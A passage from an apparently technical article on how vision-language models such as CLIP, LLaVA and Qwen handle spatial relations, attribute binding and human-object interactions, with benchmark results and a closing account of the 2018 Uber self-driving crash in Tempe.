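sofa: (−0.1 + 0 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.1

For the query "a dog to the left of a sofa", the program subtracts the dog's number from the sofa's and gets 0.2, or −0.2 if the image is mirrored. It then weights the difference and adds it to CLIP's usual score. The word "left" only determines which object's number to subtract, so it no longer matters that CLIP's caption embeddings barely distinguish left from right.

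An image search engine can do most of this work in advance. It multiplies each patch's feature vector by the patch's position, averages the results, and stores one extra vector for left and right and another for above and below. Each query then needs only a few more dot products. The repair has no trained parameters, but the patch features must be comparable with text. On What's Up's left-right photographs, the repair was right only 13% of the time with features made by running each patch through CLIP's last layers, and 77% of the time with features derived from how the encoder pools its patches.

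In a larger test with 118,287 photographs, the researchers compared each correct photograph with others that show the same two kinds of object the other way round. CLIP and the other encoders chose correctly 51% to 53% of the time without the repair and 81% to 96% with it. With 20 wrong photographs for each correct one, the correct photograph came first about 5% of the time without the repair, no better than guessing, and 37% to 75% of the time with it.

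These gains depend on a query that names the two objects and the relation separately. When a language model rephrased the queries and a simple parser had to extract these parts, average accuracy on left and right fell from 87% to 63%, mainly because the parser found a relation in only 37% of the queries. On ordinary caption search, the repair made results worse for the few captions that the parser handled. An object detector that compares the centres of the two objects' bounding boxes was about as accurate as the repair, so the repair's advantage is search speed.

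Generative models such as LLaVA avoid this pooling step, though they may still fail to use what the patches contain.

### Training on relational captions

Even if CLIP's captions seldom say what is on the left, training on captions that do may not help. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 small CLIP models from scratch on 373,528 images, varying the share of captions that state a true relation from none to all. Average accuracy at matching captions to the left-right photographs was 50.04% and didn't rise with the share. Captions with randomly chosen relations worked no worse than true ones.

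Even when every caption stated a relation, the embeddings of "left" and "right" captions had a cosine similarity of 0.987. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou point out that contrastive training doesn't have to separate two words that occur in almost the same contexts. They also trained three models on batches that included every picture's mirror image, with "left" and "right" swapped in its caption. These models scored 47% to 53%, although a probe on their image embeddings was right 71% of the time.

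Further training of an existing CLIP model didn't help either. Three versions, including one trained with hard negatives like NegCLIP's and one trained on computer-drawn scenes, all scored between 48.5% and 51.5%. The model trained on drawn scenes had fitted its training scenes almost perfectly.

Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa's small models did learn left and right from captions, which seems to conflict with these results. But those models saw strips of only a few pixels, and a reversed caption made up a much larger share of each small batch. In Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's mirrored batches, only one of 1,023 wrong captions was the exact reverse. Their largest runs were also tiny compared with CLIP's original training, so far more relational data might still help.

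Part of the loss occurs on the text side. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) compared CLIP's caption embeddings with a simple bag of words. The embeddings preserved 81% to 102% as much of the colour signal as the bag of words did, but only 16% to 22% as much of the signal for spatial relations. The relation could be identified almost perfectly from the features at the words that expressed it so, as with the patches, the information was there before the network condensed everything into one embedding.

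### A sum has no roles

Connecting each object with its own position is one case of what researchers call the binding problem. Connecting each participant in an action with its role is another. Suppose the vectors are person (1, 2), horse (3, 1), rider (2, 1) and mount (1, 3), where "mount" is the role of whatever carries the rider. For a person riding a horse, they add up to

person + rider + horse + mount = (7, 7)

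A horse riding a person has the same two participants and the same two roles, so its vectors also sum to (7, 7). Longer vectors don't help, because addition gives the same result in any order.

This problem didn't arise in the theorem about learning from two combinations per value, because the additive features there described a single object. Most experiments on binding use two objects with different colours, and swapping the colours also leaves the sum unchanged.

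CLIP seems to miss swapped colours when it compares pictures with captions. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh gave it two captions for each picture, one correct and one with the objects' colours swapped. It chose the correct caption 56% of the time for simple 3D shapes and 50% of the time for computer-drawn animals, compared with 50% for guessing.

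They then tested pictures and captions separately. For each shape, they trained one linear probe on image embeddings and another on caption embeddings to identify which of eight colours the shape was. On colour-shape pairs left out of the probes' training, the image probes were right 96% of the time and the caption probes 100%.

A program that could identify the two colours present, but not which object had which, would be right half the time, so 50% is a fairer baseline for these figures than the 12% expected from random guessing. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to record only which colours were present, and probes on those encoders reached 66% for pictures and 85% for text. CLIP did better on both, so it does encode some binding, but its perfect score for captions is only 15 points above that of the colour-only encoder. The accuracy of the image probes also fell as the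 number of objects grew, from about 90% for two objects to about 60% in crowded scenes.

A second experiment used pictures full of green spheres and red cubes. Half the pictures also contained one red sphere, which added no new colour or shape. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings detected the red sphere more than 80% of the time in pictures with up to 35 objects, but matching the images with captions stayed at chance.

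If pictures and captions both contain the binding but encode it differently, converting one encoding to the other should help. Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and trained a single matrix to convert its caption embeddings, using captions with swapped colours as hard negatives. Accuracy on the simple shapes rose from 58% to 95%. With a matrix trained on ordinary captions, accuracy on ARO's relation test rose from 63% to 82%, about the same as NegCLIP's. Many of ARO's wrong captions are absurd, so that gain may partly come from rejecting odd sentences. The gain on shapes is more convincing because swapping the colours leaves the caption equally plausible.

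### What CLIP adds up, and what it memorises

Those probes couldn't work on an embedding that was only a sum of colours and shapes. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found that CLIP's embeddings are closer to sums of whole objects. The embedding of a red cube and a blue sphere is roughly one vector for "red cube" plus another for "blue sphere". For the computer-drawn animals, sums of object vectors that also depended on position accounted for 84% of the variation in image embeddings, compared with 71% for sums of separate properties.

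In experiments that edited image embeddings, subtracting the vector for one object and adding the vector for another gave nearly the embedding of the changed scene. Subtracting the vectors for both objects reduced the accuracy of probes for whole objects from 96% to 1%, while subtracting only the vectors for their separate properties left it at 85%. The information about which colour belongs to which shape is therefore in the part of each object vector that the separate colour and shape vectors don't explain.

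The way CLIP encodes which properties belong to the same object appears to follow no simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its objects' properties, then tested them on objects with new combinations of properties. The predicted embeddings usually showed the right properties but seldom the right objects. For image embeddings, accuracy on whole objects never exceeded 20%. CLIP seems to have learned something like a separate entry for each combination. If its image and text networks do this differently, there is no reason to expect their embeddings to match for a combination that was missing from training. Uselis and colleagues offer this as a likely explanation of CLIP's failure but haven't shown that it is the cause.

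Small models can learn a rule that carries over to new combinations. The researchers trained pairs of networks from scratch in the same way as CLIP, with about 20 million parameters each and a single embedding of 512 numbers per scene. In the main experiments, the "pictures" were lists of symbols instead of pixels. Every test scene consisted of combinations absent from training.

With 400 possible objects, the models had to train on about half of them to recognise new ones reliably. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was usually enough. With 125,000, accuracy rose from below chance to almost perfect as the share used in training increased from 30% to 40%. Recognising separate properties took much less training.

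Multiplication fits these models' embeddings better than addition. The rider and the horse show why it helps. Multiply each participant's vector by its role's vector, number by number, and then add the results:

person × rider + horse × mount = (2, 2) + (3, 3) = (5, 5)

horse × rider + person × mount = (6, 1) + (1, 6) = (7, 7)

The two scenes now have different embeddings, and the same rule works for any new pair. Uselis and colleagues tried several formulas of this kind. The most successful added the vectors of all the properties to a product across both objects. Among about 500 trained models, this formula best predicted the embeddings of those that recognised new combinations best. When the researchers applied the formula to CLIP, they could recover the separate properties but almost never the whole objects.

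### An impossibility proof and working models

In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) set out to prove that a model like CLIP can't represent basic content and also represent attribute binding, spatial relations or negation correctly. Their argument applies to models that give each picture and caption one embedding of length 1 and measure the match by cosine similarity.

Their proof for binding has three steps. A picture of a car and a ball should match the captions "car" and "ball" and no others, so its embedding should point midway between those of the two objects. Colouring an object should move its embedding only slightly, towards that of the colour word. So a red car is

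(1 − δ) × car + p × red

where δ and p are small numbers, and p is the same for a red ball if red suits both objects equally. Adding a red car and a black ball then gives, apart from the overall length,

(1 − δ) × (car + ball) + p × red + q × black

A black car and a red ball give the same result, so the two scenes have identical embeddings.

The conclusion depends on assumptions stronger than the conditions Kang and colleagues set for an ideal model. Those conditions mostly require one similarity to exceed another, or two embeddings to differ. The proof assumes that each embedding lies at the exact point that maximises a particular sum of similarities, and that colour moves an object's embedding only towards the colour word, apart from random variation. A model could satisfy the inequalities without meeting either assumption.

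For instance, a model could embed a cube as (1, 0, 0) and a sphere as (0, 1, 0). It could then embed a picture of a red cube with a blue sphere as (1, 1, 0.1) and one of a blue cube with a red sphere as (1, 1, −0.1), before scaling both to length 1. Both pictures match "cube" and "sphere" equally well. If each caption has the same embedding as its picture, each picture is only slightly more similar to its own caption (1.00) than to the other (0.99).

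The models of Uselis and colleagues use one embedding per scene and cosine similarity, exactly as Kang and colleagues specify, and they recognise both properties and whole objects. The proof doesn't cover their multiplicative term, which is neither a step towards the colour word nor random variation. The models therefore contradict the general claim that one embedding can't represent both content and binding. Uselis and colleagues don't test negation or spatial relations, but the small models of Yamamoto and colleagues provide similar evidence for left and right, in an equally simple world.

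The proof still describes the trained CLIP fairly well, since CLIP's embeddings are close to sums. Kang and colleagues' remedy also doesn't depend on the proof. They compare every word of the caption with every image patch and train a small network to score the resulting grid of similarities. They replace the rows for words such as "left of" with fixed patterns, because the original rows were of little use. Accuracy rose from 30.5% to 63.7% on What's Up, and from 20.2% to 39.9% on a colour-binding test with simple shapes. Guessing would give 25% on both tests.

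### From left and right to riding

Mirroring a photograph of someone riding a horse gives another photograph of someone riding a horse. Information about riding therefore can't be in the odd part of the embedding, so Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's method can't detect it. They limit their conclusions to left/right and above/below relations. Their repair wouldn't help either, since a person can be above a horse in the picture without riding it.

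Pooling may also lose less information about riding. Swapping the positions of a dog and a sofa leaves both looking the same, but a rider has a different posture from someone standing beside the horse. If one patch shows a bent leg across the horse's flank, that patch's contribution can still be detectable after the patches are summed. A pooled embedding might then distinguish riding from leading without binding participants to roles. Binding becomes necessary when either participant could have either role, as when one child carries another.

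*RelateAnything* (2026) offers some support for treating spatial relations and actions differently. Its relation predictor has one branch for the geometry of the two objects' bounding boxes and another for appearance, and it learns how much weight to give each branch for each predicate. It came to rely on geometry for relations such as left, right and near, and on appearance for actions.

Verb probes show that appearance features contain information about actions. In *Dynamic Scene Understanding from Vision-Language Representations*, Pruss, Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2025) trained linear probes to name the main verb in a photograph from the frozen features of CLIP, BLIP, BLIP-2 and DINOv2. BLIP-2 did best, and encoders whose probes named verbs more accurately generally led to better detection of human-object interactions. Adding BLIP-2's features to an existing detector raised its HICO-DET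 score from 44.32 to 46.49. However, different verbs usually occur with different objects, so a probe could name "slicing" because the picture contains a knife.

HICO's known-object test avoids this problem. In that test, simple classifiers trained on an ImageNet network's frozen features did better than chance, so even a network trained to name objects had kept some information about what people were doing with them.

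Riding also requires support. In *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used indoor photographs to test whether a linear classifier could detect from a model's features that one outlined region, such as a sheet of paper, rests on another, such as a table. They trained the classifier on the difference between the two regions' average features. Features from DINOv2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion worked well, and better than CLIP's.

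A probe of this form can't fully identify which thing supports which. It gives every region one number and outputs "yes" if the difference between two numbers exceeds a threshold. Suppose Ann is riding a black horse and Ben a white one. The probe should output "yes" for the two true pairings of rider and horse and "no" for the two false ones. But the differences for the true pairings have the same sum as those for the false ones, so the true pairings can't both exceed the threshold if neither false one does. A good score can therefore show that the features mark things that rest on something, but a probe that identifies who is riding which horse would have to combine the two regions in some other way, such as by multiplying their features.

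Zhan and colleagues also didn't test people on horses, where a small gap between person and horse can decide whether the person is riding. The probes that detected touching circles almost perfectly did so on a white background. A direct test of riding would need photographs of the same people and horses, with some people mounted and others standing close by. Abtahi and Maksud's pictures are a possible starting point for testing roles. They cover 12 actions, including carrying and lifting, and vary both the colour and the side of the person who acts, so a probe couldn't identify the agent by colour or side alone. But there are only 192 pictures, so a probe would have few examples of each action to train on.

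## Systems in use: current multimodal models and the 2018 Uber crash

Generative vision-language models avoid the pooling step in which CLIP loses information about where each object is, and the best of them hardly ever confuse a mug on a table with a mug under it. They still make many mistakes when a picture contains several people or objects and they must match each relation to the right ones.

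### Learning a relation from a few pictures

*Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (Fu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared generative models with people on two tests. In both, the model receives example pictures labelled 1 or 0, must work out which relation the pictures labelled 1 share, and then labels a new picture. Guessing would be right half the time.

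The first test, Bongard-HOI, uses photographs of actions. If the relation is "person riding a bicycle", the pictures labelled 0 also show a person and a bicycle, but in a different relation. Recognising the objects therefore doesn't help, as in HICO's known-object test. Fu and colleagues tested GPT-4o and the older GPT-4V on about 1,150 problems each, with nine labelled photographs per problem. Judging by their test statistics, both models scored about 75%. In 2022, the Bongard-HOI paper had reported 91% for people and 62% for the best specialised system of that time.

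The second test, the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, has 23 rules about abstract shapes, such as two shapes being the same or mirroring each other. Each rule involves between two and six shapes. The researchers tested five models with one to nine examples, and ran each combination of rule and number of examples ten times. People did better than all five models. On rules with six shapes, four of the models did no better than guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than guessing, but its test statistic implies an accuracy of at most about 64% on these rules.

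Each additional shape made the test harder for people as well as models, lowering the odds of a right answer (the ratio of right to wrong answers) by about 12% for people and by 11% to 17% for the models. So the models fell to the level of guessing mainly because they started lower. They also learned less from each further example, which raised their odds by only 4% to 10%, compared with about 19% for people.

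Fu and colleagues suspect that the models struggle with separating the objects in a crowded picture rather than with relations themselves. Asking GPT-4 to describe the pictures or think through their relations before answering did not help. The test also requires finding a rule from very few examples, so a model can fail even if it perceives every shape correctly. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

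### Several people in one photograph

When a photograph shows several people, a model also has to decide who is doing what. HICO-DET is a poor test of this for generative models, because it counts a correct answer as wrong if the annotators left it out. Lei and colleagues therefore turned 1,274 of its test photographs into multiple-choice questions. Each question has four options, and more than one can be right. If a photograph doesn't show whether someone is boarding an aeroplane or leaving it, both count as right.

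To find wrong options, a program listed the actions people could perform with the object, and three generative models discarded any that might be true. The researchers then checked every question by hand and added harder wrong options, such as what another person in the photograph is doing.

The table shows how often each system chose exactly the right set of options. A random choice would succeed about 7% of the time. The first two systems are specialised detectors.

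| System | System must find the person | Person's box supplied | Everyone in the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOLa | 19.78 | – | 11.54 |
| CMD-SE | 20.33 | – | 14.13 |
| InternVL3-38B | 20.33 | 35.64 | 22.68 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 26.06 | 35.01 | 23.16 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.08 | 32.57 | 23.31 |

Qwen3-VL scored 0.08 mainly because it produced hardly any valid boxes, and its score rose to 32.57 once the researchers supplied the box. The comparison with the detectors is also uneven, because they ranked actions from their full list and got credit only for options among their top five, while the generative models chose from the four options.

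Even with the box supplied, the best model got only about a third of the questions exactly right. This measure is strict, because a model fails a question if it recognises that someone is jumping but omits that they are also holding a surfboard. Such omissions were common. On average, 75% of the options Qwen2.5-VL-32B chose were right, but it chose only 67% of the right options.

Another kind of mistake apparently occurs when a model recognises an action in the scene but assigns it to the wrong person. In five generative models, between 21.6% and 24.6% of the wrong answers named something that another person nearby was doing. In one photograph, Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered that a defending player was throwing a ball when the player was blocking it.

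Faure, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ActionLens*, found the same weakness in models tested on film clips. In 2,000 of their questions, one person is in a red box and another is in a blue box. The model has to choose what the person in the blue box is doing, and one of the wrong options is always what the person in the red box is doing. The best open model, Qwen3.5-27B, was right 67.7% of the time and the worst, LLaVA-Video-7B, 34.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. When they were wrong, most models chose the action of the person in the red box more often than they would have by picking among the wrong options at random.

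Model size doesn't explain the differences, since a version of Qwen3.5 with only 4 billion parameters scored about 66%. The way a question identifies the person mattered more. Accuracy fell when Faure and colleagues replaced the coloured boxes with coordinates. Describing the person in words recovered 5.55 to 13.25 points, but every model they compared still did best with the boxes.

*ActionLens* also tests other skills, such as noticing that an action has changed. On 1,194 questions covering all the skills, people scored 91.0%, GPT-5.2 scored 67.6% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 44.6%. The largest gap was in judging which of two people is watching someone, where people scored 89.6% and the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 47.2%. Watching someone involves no contact, and the only evidence may be the angle of a head. The human scores are high partly because the researchers revised the questions over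 14 rounds until people could answer them reliably. In the first round, people scored 53%.

### Training a model to name interactions

Engineers can try to reduce these mistakes by training generative models on labelled interactions. In *HOI-R1*, Chen, Xiong and Yanai (2025) trained three small models to do the HICO-DET task entirely in text. The prompt lists the 80 kinds of object and the verbs allowed for each. The model writes out its reasoning, then the coordinates of each person and object, and the verbs that connect them.

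Training has two stages. The model first learns to imitate reasoning written by GPT-4o mini, together with the correct labels. The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes four answers for each picture, and a program gives each answer a reward. Training then makes answers with rewards above the average for the four more likely, and those with rewards below it less likely.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
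|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8.39 | 16.77 | 18.33 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 16.16 | 22.46 | 23.35 |
| Rex-Omni-3B | – | 25.30 | 25.24 |

These are mAP scores on HICO-DET's default test. Imitation produced most of the gain, and 40 steps of reinforcement learning added at most 1.6 points. All three models remain far below the best specialised detector, which scores 49.06.

The reward has separate parts for correct formatting, correct labels and accurate boxes. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B by reinforcement learning alone for 1,000 steps, which raised its score to 13.25 with the full reward. It reached 12.49 without the label part and only 9.63 without the box part. The model evidently gained more from learning to place boxes than from learning to name objects and actions.

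The formulas also don't check whether each verb is assigned to the right person. The program compares the model's verbs with all the verbs labelled in the picture, and separately compares its boxes with the labelled boxes. Suppose one person is riding a bicycle and another is holding one. A model that draws every box correctly but swaps the two verbs gets the same reward as a model that makes no mistake. Reinforcement learning with this reward therefore doesn't directly discourage attributing one person's action to another.

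### Asking about each action separately

HarnessHOI, the system by Cai and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged and prompts it with more questions. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, first locates the people and objects in a photograph. It then predicts what each person might be doing, which can reveal something it missed. In one photograph, it found a book only at this second step. If it still can't locate an object clearly, it can request up to two close-ups of parts of the picture.

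The system next checks whether each person and object seem to interact at all. For the pairs that might, it checks every action that is possible with that kind of object. The model outputs "true", "false" or "unknown", and the probability of "true" becomes the score. For the person with the book, the scores were 0.986 for holding and 0.980 for reading.

| Version | mAP on HICO-DET |
|---|---|
| One direct answer | 15.62 |
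| Eight direct answers, merged | 19.84 |
| Separate questions about the people and objects found at first | 31.45 |
| Full system without close-ups | 32.80 |
| Full system | 33.20 |

Looking again at close-ups of parts of the picture added only 0.4 points, and the model used them for fewer than one photograph in five on average. Most of the improvement came from the separate questions. For pairs where the model had proposed an interaction, keeping only the proposed actions gave a score of 18.35. Adding its answers about all the other possible actions raised the score to 29.85.

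Qwen3.5-9B could therefore recognise many interactions that it didn't mention when asked for a list. This fits the third possible cause of failure, in which a model represents a relation but doesn't use it. Part of the gain may come from the scoring method, because mAP rewards a long list with well-ordered scores, but ordering can't account for most of it. The model's single direct answer would score only 21.58 even if the correct answers were used to put it in the best possible order.

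The system did much worse on "no interaction", the label for a person who is near an object but not doing anything with it. It scored 9.55 on the 80 "no interaction" categories and 36.84 on the 520 categories with an action. In the known-object test, the scores were 17.73 and 39.79.

Missing labels explain some of this difference, because a system gets no credit for a correct answer that nobody labelled. *Diagnosing Human-object Interaction Detectors* (2023) leaves out all 80 of HICO-DET's "no interaction" categories because many pairs of people and objects that aren't interacting have no label in the dataset.

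However, missing labels can't explain why a system overlooks labelled pairs. HarnessHOI detected 51% of the labelled pairs without an interaction, compared with 69% of those with one. Errors in the boxes may have caused some of these misses, as objects that nobody is using may be smaller or further away. The results still give little reason to trust the system to distinguish someone using a bicycle from someone standing near it.

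### Actions that aren't there

A generative model may also assert a relation that the picture doesn't show, for example by answering "yes" when asked whether a person leading a horse is riding it. Researchers call this relation hallucination. *ChainMPQ* (2025) describes it as detecting the objects correctly but misidentifying the relation between them, and cites an estimate that nearly 40% of these models' hallucinations concern relations.

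The co-occurrence prior is one likely reason. A generative model contains a language model that has learned from text what people usually do with horses, so it can assign "riding" a high probability before the picture has any influence. Qu and Xie found that LLaVA-1.5 tends to answer "Yes" when the words often occur together, which fits this explanation.

Two widely used tests are R-Bench, which uses yes-or-no questions about relations in photographs, and Reefknot, which also uses multiple-choice questions. *When Relations Break* (2026) reports results for five small open models on 3,466 questions from R-Bench. Four scored between 78.02% and 81.16%, and the fifth, DeepSeek-Janus 7B, scored 64.66%.

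DeepSeek-Janus scored exactly the same when the researchers rotated the pictures by 90 or 270 degrees. It may have given the same answer to every question. If so, a model could score about 65% on this set without using the pictures, and a score of 81% is only about halfway between that and a perfect score.

The other four models scored 1.4 to 6 points lower when the pictures were on their side. The questions and objects were the same, so a model that relied only on the prior, meaning what the objects usually do together, would have given the same answers. These models must use something else in the picture, at least sometimes. Their remaining errors could still come from the prior or from failing to recognise the relation. Separating the two would require a test that shows the same objects in both their usual relation and an unusual one.

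### The newest published results

None of these tests includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models of late 2026. The newest results, from November 2026, are for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on CueClash, Dan's set of computer-drawn scenes. CueClash tests spatial relations such as touching, not actions.

Half of the statements contradict the simplest clue in the picture, such as two objects appearing to meet. In the table, the first number is overall accuracy, and the second is how many percentage points lower accuracy was on that half than on the other. A program that relied entirely on the clue would have an accuracy of 50% and a gap of 100 points.

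| Model | One picture | Picture and a second view | Picture and a map from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86 / 21 | 86 / 3 | 93 / 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78 / 35 | 83 / 30 | 93 / 5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82 / 25 | 83 / 9 | 92 / 5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70 / 24 | 68 / 24 | 66 / 17 |

All four models did much better than the clue alone would allow, but they made more mistakes when it was misleading. Asking them to reason step by step improved accuracy by at most 2 points. A map from above, showing where the objects stand, removed most of the gap for the three commercial models, which again suggests that their main difficulty was recovering the layout from the picture. Qwen3-VL seems to have trouble using a known layout too, since the map didn't improve its accuracy.

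Current models fail less often than older ones and have nearly solved What's Up, the test with mugs and tables. But CueClash and *ActionLens* show that a high score on such simple pictures doesn't carry over to misleading views or to scenes with several people.

### The 2018 Uber crash

A wrong category can do serious harm when a machine acts on it. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings on the crash in 2019 in report HAR-19/03, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 71 kilometres an hour.

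The software predicted an object's path from its category and its earlier positions, but whenever the category changed, it stopped using the earlier positions. Suppose an object is 7 metres from the car's path at one moment and 6.3 metres from it half a second later. From these two positions, a program can calculate that the object is approaching at 1.4 metres a second, a walking pace, and will reach the path in another 4.5 seconds. It can't calculate this from the latest position alone.

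| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
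| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Most times the software changed the woman's category, it treated her as stationary again. When a category lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane beside the car's, as vehicles and cyclists usually do. It never predicted that she would cross the road. By the time it placed her in the car's path, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around her. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car was already slowing slightly for a planned turn, but the software did not begin to slow it for the woman until 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit her at about 63 kilometres an hour.

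The Uber crash shows how much can depend on the category a system assigns, but it isn't a clear example of failing to recognise a relation. In a clear example, the system would identify the person and the bicycle correctly but get the relation between them wrong. Uber's software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. It also didn't need to recognise that she was pushing the bicycle, because her successive positions would have shown that she was crossing.

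A relation label might still have helped. Predicting that a bicycle will follow its lane makes sense when someone is riding it, but a person pushing a bicycle often crosses the road as a pedestrian does. The crash record can't show how much difference a label would have made, because so much else went wrong. Uber's designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was looking at a phone. The Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Uber later changed the software to keep using an object's earlier positions when its category changes. The software can then predict that something is about to cross the car's path even if it can't tell whether a person is pushing a bicycle or riding it.
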